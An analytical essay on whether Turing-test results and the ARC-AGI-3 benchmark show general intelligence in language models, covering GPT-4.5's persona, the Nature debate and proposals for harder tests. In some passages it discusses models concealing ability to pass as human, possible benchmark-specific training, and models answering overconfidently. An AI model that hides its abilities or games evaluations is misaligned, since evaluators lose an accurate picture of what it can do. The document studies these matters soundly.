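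GPT-4.5 went from 36% to 73% when the researchers gave it a persona. The persona added no ability and required the model to hide some, since the researchers told it to keep most replies under five words and not to pretend to know much about the world.

Hiding ability can help because too much knowledge makes judges suspicious, whereas knowing more never lowers a student's mark in an exam.

Some ability is still necessary, since ELIZA could not have followed the persona instructions. With the same persona, GPT-4.5 did much better than Llama 3.1, by a gap too large to be chance. But in the 15-minute games GPT-5, a much newer and more capable model than Llama, did only slightly better than it. Once a model can chat casually in a given style, further ability seems to help little.

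The judges' preference for small talk helps explain this. A question like "What did you do today?" has no wrong answer, and a weak model can answer it about as plausibly as a strong one. Jones and Bergen suggest that people now look for social intelligence because computers have become so good at logic and arithmetic. Paying judges for correct verdicts may not change their habits. Rahimov and colleagues offered such a bonus, yet their software classified 11 of the 31 conversations with the persona model as being about the weather.

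Benjamin Bergen told UC San Diego that the test is "increasingly" measuring humanlikeness. The results fit this view, though seeming human also takes some ability. A candidate has to recognise a joke, for example, and judge how much detail a stranger wants.

Studies of human intelligence suggest a way to check how much general ability the test measures. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without using the literature on human testing. In that literature, general intelligence is a common factor that explains why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers could give 20 or more models the same persona and see whether the models that do best on other tests also have the highest win rates. Jones and Bergen's three-party studies used the persona with only three models, which is too few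 to tell.

### The case that general intelligence has arrived

In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the machine-learning researcher Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy. (Leon Bergen is not the Benjamin Bergen who ran the Turing tests with Jones.) They conclude that current language models are generally intelligent by reasonable standards.

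Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, quotes their fuller version, which requires "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities". Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means doing well in them. They accept that there is no exact threshold for what counts as sufficient, and rely instead on clear cases, such as people.

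In the university's account of the comment, Erika Johnson reports its view that a system can be generally intelligent without being perfect, mastering every task, working like a human brain or surpassing humans. People are generally intelligent although no person is perfect or can do everything, so it would be unfair to demand either of a machine.

Chen and colleagues then describe three levels of evidence, which ZDNet Korea's *튜링테스트는 통과했지만…AI가 사람처럼 생각할 필요가 있을까* sets out in detail:

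- **Turing-test level:** passing school exams, holding an adequate conversation and doing simple reasoning.
- **Expert level:** winning gold medals at international olympiads, solving doctoral-level problems in several fields, writing and debugging complex code, and using dozens of languages.
- **Superhuman level:** making revolutionary discoveries and consistently beating the best experts.

They think current models have reached expert level, and that nobody should demand the superhuman level because people don't reach it either. GPT-4.5's 73% win rate is evidence for the lowest level, so their argument would still hold if that rate showed only that the model seems human. The olympiad medals and doctoral-level problems would still support it.

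They also answer ten objections, including these:

| Objection | Answer |
|---|---|
| Models only recombine their training data | They solve new, unpublished mathematics problems, and training on code improves their reasoning in other fields |
| They have no model of the world | They only need to answer "what if" questions, such as what happens to a glass and a pillow dropped on tiles |
| They have no body | People would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio |
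| They have no goals of their own | An oracle that answered every question accurately would be intelligent even if it spoke only when asked |
| They need far more examples than a child | A chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year |
| They confidently state falsehoods | People also have false memories and biases |

The chess answer is one of the weaker ones, because although the two masters are equally good at chess, the one who learned in a year will probably pick up the next game faster. Whether this matters depends on the definition of intelligence, and Chen and colleagues look at what a system can already do. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* recounts the AI researcher François Chollet's 2019 argument that benchmarks measure skill rather than intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill with enough training data.

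The AAAI survey suggests that many experts disagree with Chen and colleagues, who attribute the disagreement to vague definitions, fear of losing jobs and commercial interests. These factors may explain why people disagree, but they don't show who is right.

### Replies to the comment

Several critics think the definition changes during the argument. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story points out that Chen and colleagues begin with the tasks humans can do, then call it bias to require the ones that involve a body. An alien who communicates by radio might be intelligent without being generally intelligent in their original sense. Will Conner thinks general intelligence plausibly requires forming new goals in new situations and adapting to pursue them. The oracle example assumes it doesn't, which is the point in dispute. *Turing cycles* (2026),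 a blog post, objects that Chen and colleagues shift from "general intelligence" to the more specific term AGI.

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, expands a reply to *Nature* that he wrote with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence in new situations, and that good results on known tests don't establish that competence. Developers can train models on the tests themselves or on similar material, and the models may then do much worse when the task changes slightly.

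Marcus and colleagues use the chatbot Eugene Goostman to show that the Turing test is easy to game. Goostman is a poor comparison for GPT-4.5, which judges usually picked as the human over a real person. The effect of GPT-4.5's persona on its results would have been better evidence for their argument. They also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. This is weak evidence of AI's ability, because productivity also depends on how quickly companies change the way they work.

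Their most relevant evidence is an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as the people. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models answered confidently. An evaluation that checked only the final answers would have missed this difference. A good judge in a long Turing test might find it by asking how sure a candidate is and why.

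Other critics object to inferring intelligence from behaviour at all. In *AI and the human mind*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) argues that nobody has a complete explanation of human thought, whereas engineers know how language models work. He thinks that predicting the next piece of text is enough to explain what the models do. He would accept that a system has general intelligence only if its known mechanism could not fully explain its behaviour.

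This standard is too strict, because a complete explanation of the brain would disqualify people too. Knowing that a model predicts text also doesn't explain how it solves a particular problem. Leon Bergen told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better version of the argument on Daily Nous. He repeats the look-up-table objection, then adds that the origin of behaviour is relevant evidence. A shopper can usually recognise real fruit at a glance, but should look more closely after learning that convincing imitations are common. Similarly, a conversation is weaker evidence of intelligence when it comes from a machine that engineers trained on human writing. This is a good reason to demand more evidence from a machine, but Maudlin goes further, saying that no output would be enough by itself.

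Salvaggio calls it circular to build a system to produce the signs of intelligence and then use those signs as proof that it is intelligent. This is a serious problem for Turing tests, because a model can learn to sound human from human text. It is less of a problem for mathematics, where a new proof is correct or incorrect regardless of how the system learned to write it.

### A test without conversation

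ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, tests a machine in unfamiliar games. The machine gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. It has to try actions, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach that goal.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. The reference player for each game is the second-best of ten people playing it for the first time. The score for each level is

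(reference player's actions / machine's actions)²

up to a maximum of 100%. If the reference player needs 10 actions and the machine needs 20, it scores 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more. The square punishes machines that try everything until something works.

People solved every game, but in March all the leading models scored below 1%, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.26%. Its predecessor, GPT-5, had passed Jones and Bergen's 15-minute test. No model is known to have taken both tests, but GPT-5 would probably not have done much better on the games than its successor. So when GPT-5 passed as human, it was almost certainly very bad at something people can do without special training. The judges did not discover this because a casual chat gave them no reason to look for it.

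GPT-6 Astra did far better in September 2026. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% on another setup, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories, and there it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

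The choice of setup therefore mattered about as much for Astra as the persona did for GPT-4.5. But the persona told GPT-4.5 how to behave, while the second setup helped Astra remember its own work without telling it how to play. So the higher score is better evidence of ability, although the standard setup allows a fairer comparison between companies.

ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet" (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*). ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games test only a small part of that ability because they have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most problems outside games.

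ARC-AGI-3 and a short Turing test therefore have almost opposite strengths:

| | Five-minute text test | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Convince a judge that the machine is human | Work out an unfamiliar game and win it |
| Scoring | A judge's opinion | A count of actions |
| Effect of exceeding human ability | Can expose the machine | No penalty |
| Language, humour and knowledge of the world | Important | Hardly tested |
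| Choice of questions | A judge can change them at any time | The games are fixed in advance |

A judge can ask why a joke is funny, whether an apology was sincere or what to say to a grieving colleague, none of which ARC-AGI-3 can test. ARC-AGI-3 can show whether a machine learns from its own experiments, which is hard to see in a chat.

Developers can also prepare for the format of a public benchmark. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, nearly four times the previous record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a much smaller improvement on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. In one Witness game that combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8. The Witness results are a reason not to treat the whole rise on ARC-AGI-3 as a gain in general ability, though they don't prove that Anthropic trained the model for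 the benchmark.

By 22 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 used the more helpful setup, so its score is not comparable with Astra's 62.7%. The benchmark no longer distinguishes between these models, though a Turing test might.

As far as is known, Astra has not been given a Turing test. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) evaluates Astra against many proposed tests of general intelligence, but for the Turing test it lists only evidence from earlier GPT models. It also notes that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

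### Whether a harder Turing test would show general intelligence

Rahimov and colleagues think the solution is a harder Turing test, with longer sessions, expert judges, strong incentives and real tasks, such as building a website, making a video or placing an online order. Judges could compare the machine with an expert, such as a professional programmer. If they consistently could not tell the machine from a person under these conditions, Rahimov and colleagues would count this as robust evidence of human-level intelligence, "albeit, in the virtual world".

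The real tasks are the most important improvement, because a judge can check whether a website works regardless of the machine's personality. A short chat is not enough, since even a tiny model with a persona fooled more than half of the judges in Rahimov and colleagues' two-minute test. Judges caught it more often in their harder test, but this doesn't show that a machine would need general intelligence to pass that test.

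A session would also need many different tasks. If a machine fails at a fraction *f* of all ordinary computer tasks, and a judge picks *k* of them at random, the chance of seeing no failure is

(1 − *f*)^*k*

A two-hour session has room for 12 ten-minute tasks. A machine that fails at a tenth of all tasks would complete all 12 about 28% of the time. With three judges and 36 tasks, the chance falls to about 2%. Judges would need more tasks than this, because people also fail at some tasks, so a single failure wouldn't identify the machine. Tests in one profession, which Rahimov and colleagues also suggest, would show competence in that profession but not generality.

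Their proposal to let both candidates use the internet and even other AI systems could undermine the test. Such access is realistic, but if the foil asks a chatbot to build the website, the judge will be comparing one machine's work with another's, and a pass would show very little. Organisers could allow search engines and ordinary software but ban the foil from using language models.

A machine that can build the website in two minutes would still have to hide its speed to pass, so a failure would be weak evidence about its ability. Organisers could solve this by having independent experts mark the finished work without knowing who produced it, while the judge separately decides which candidate is the machine. A machine would then get credit for excellent work in many fields even if it was easy to recognise.

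If the tasks were varied enough and the human foils could not use chatbots, repeated passes would be strong evidence of general competence at work done on a computer. They would not be evidence of physical skills or of learning over several months. Rahimov and colleagues seem to accept the first limit, since they say a true test of intelligence should extend to physical environments.

Metaculus's question on the first general AI system also requires more than conversation, since the two-hour test is only one of its four conditions. The other three are easier to check and don't require the machine to hide its ability, but developers can prepare for them in advance.
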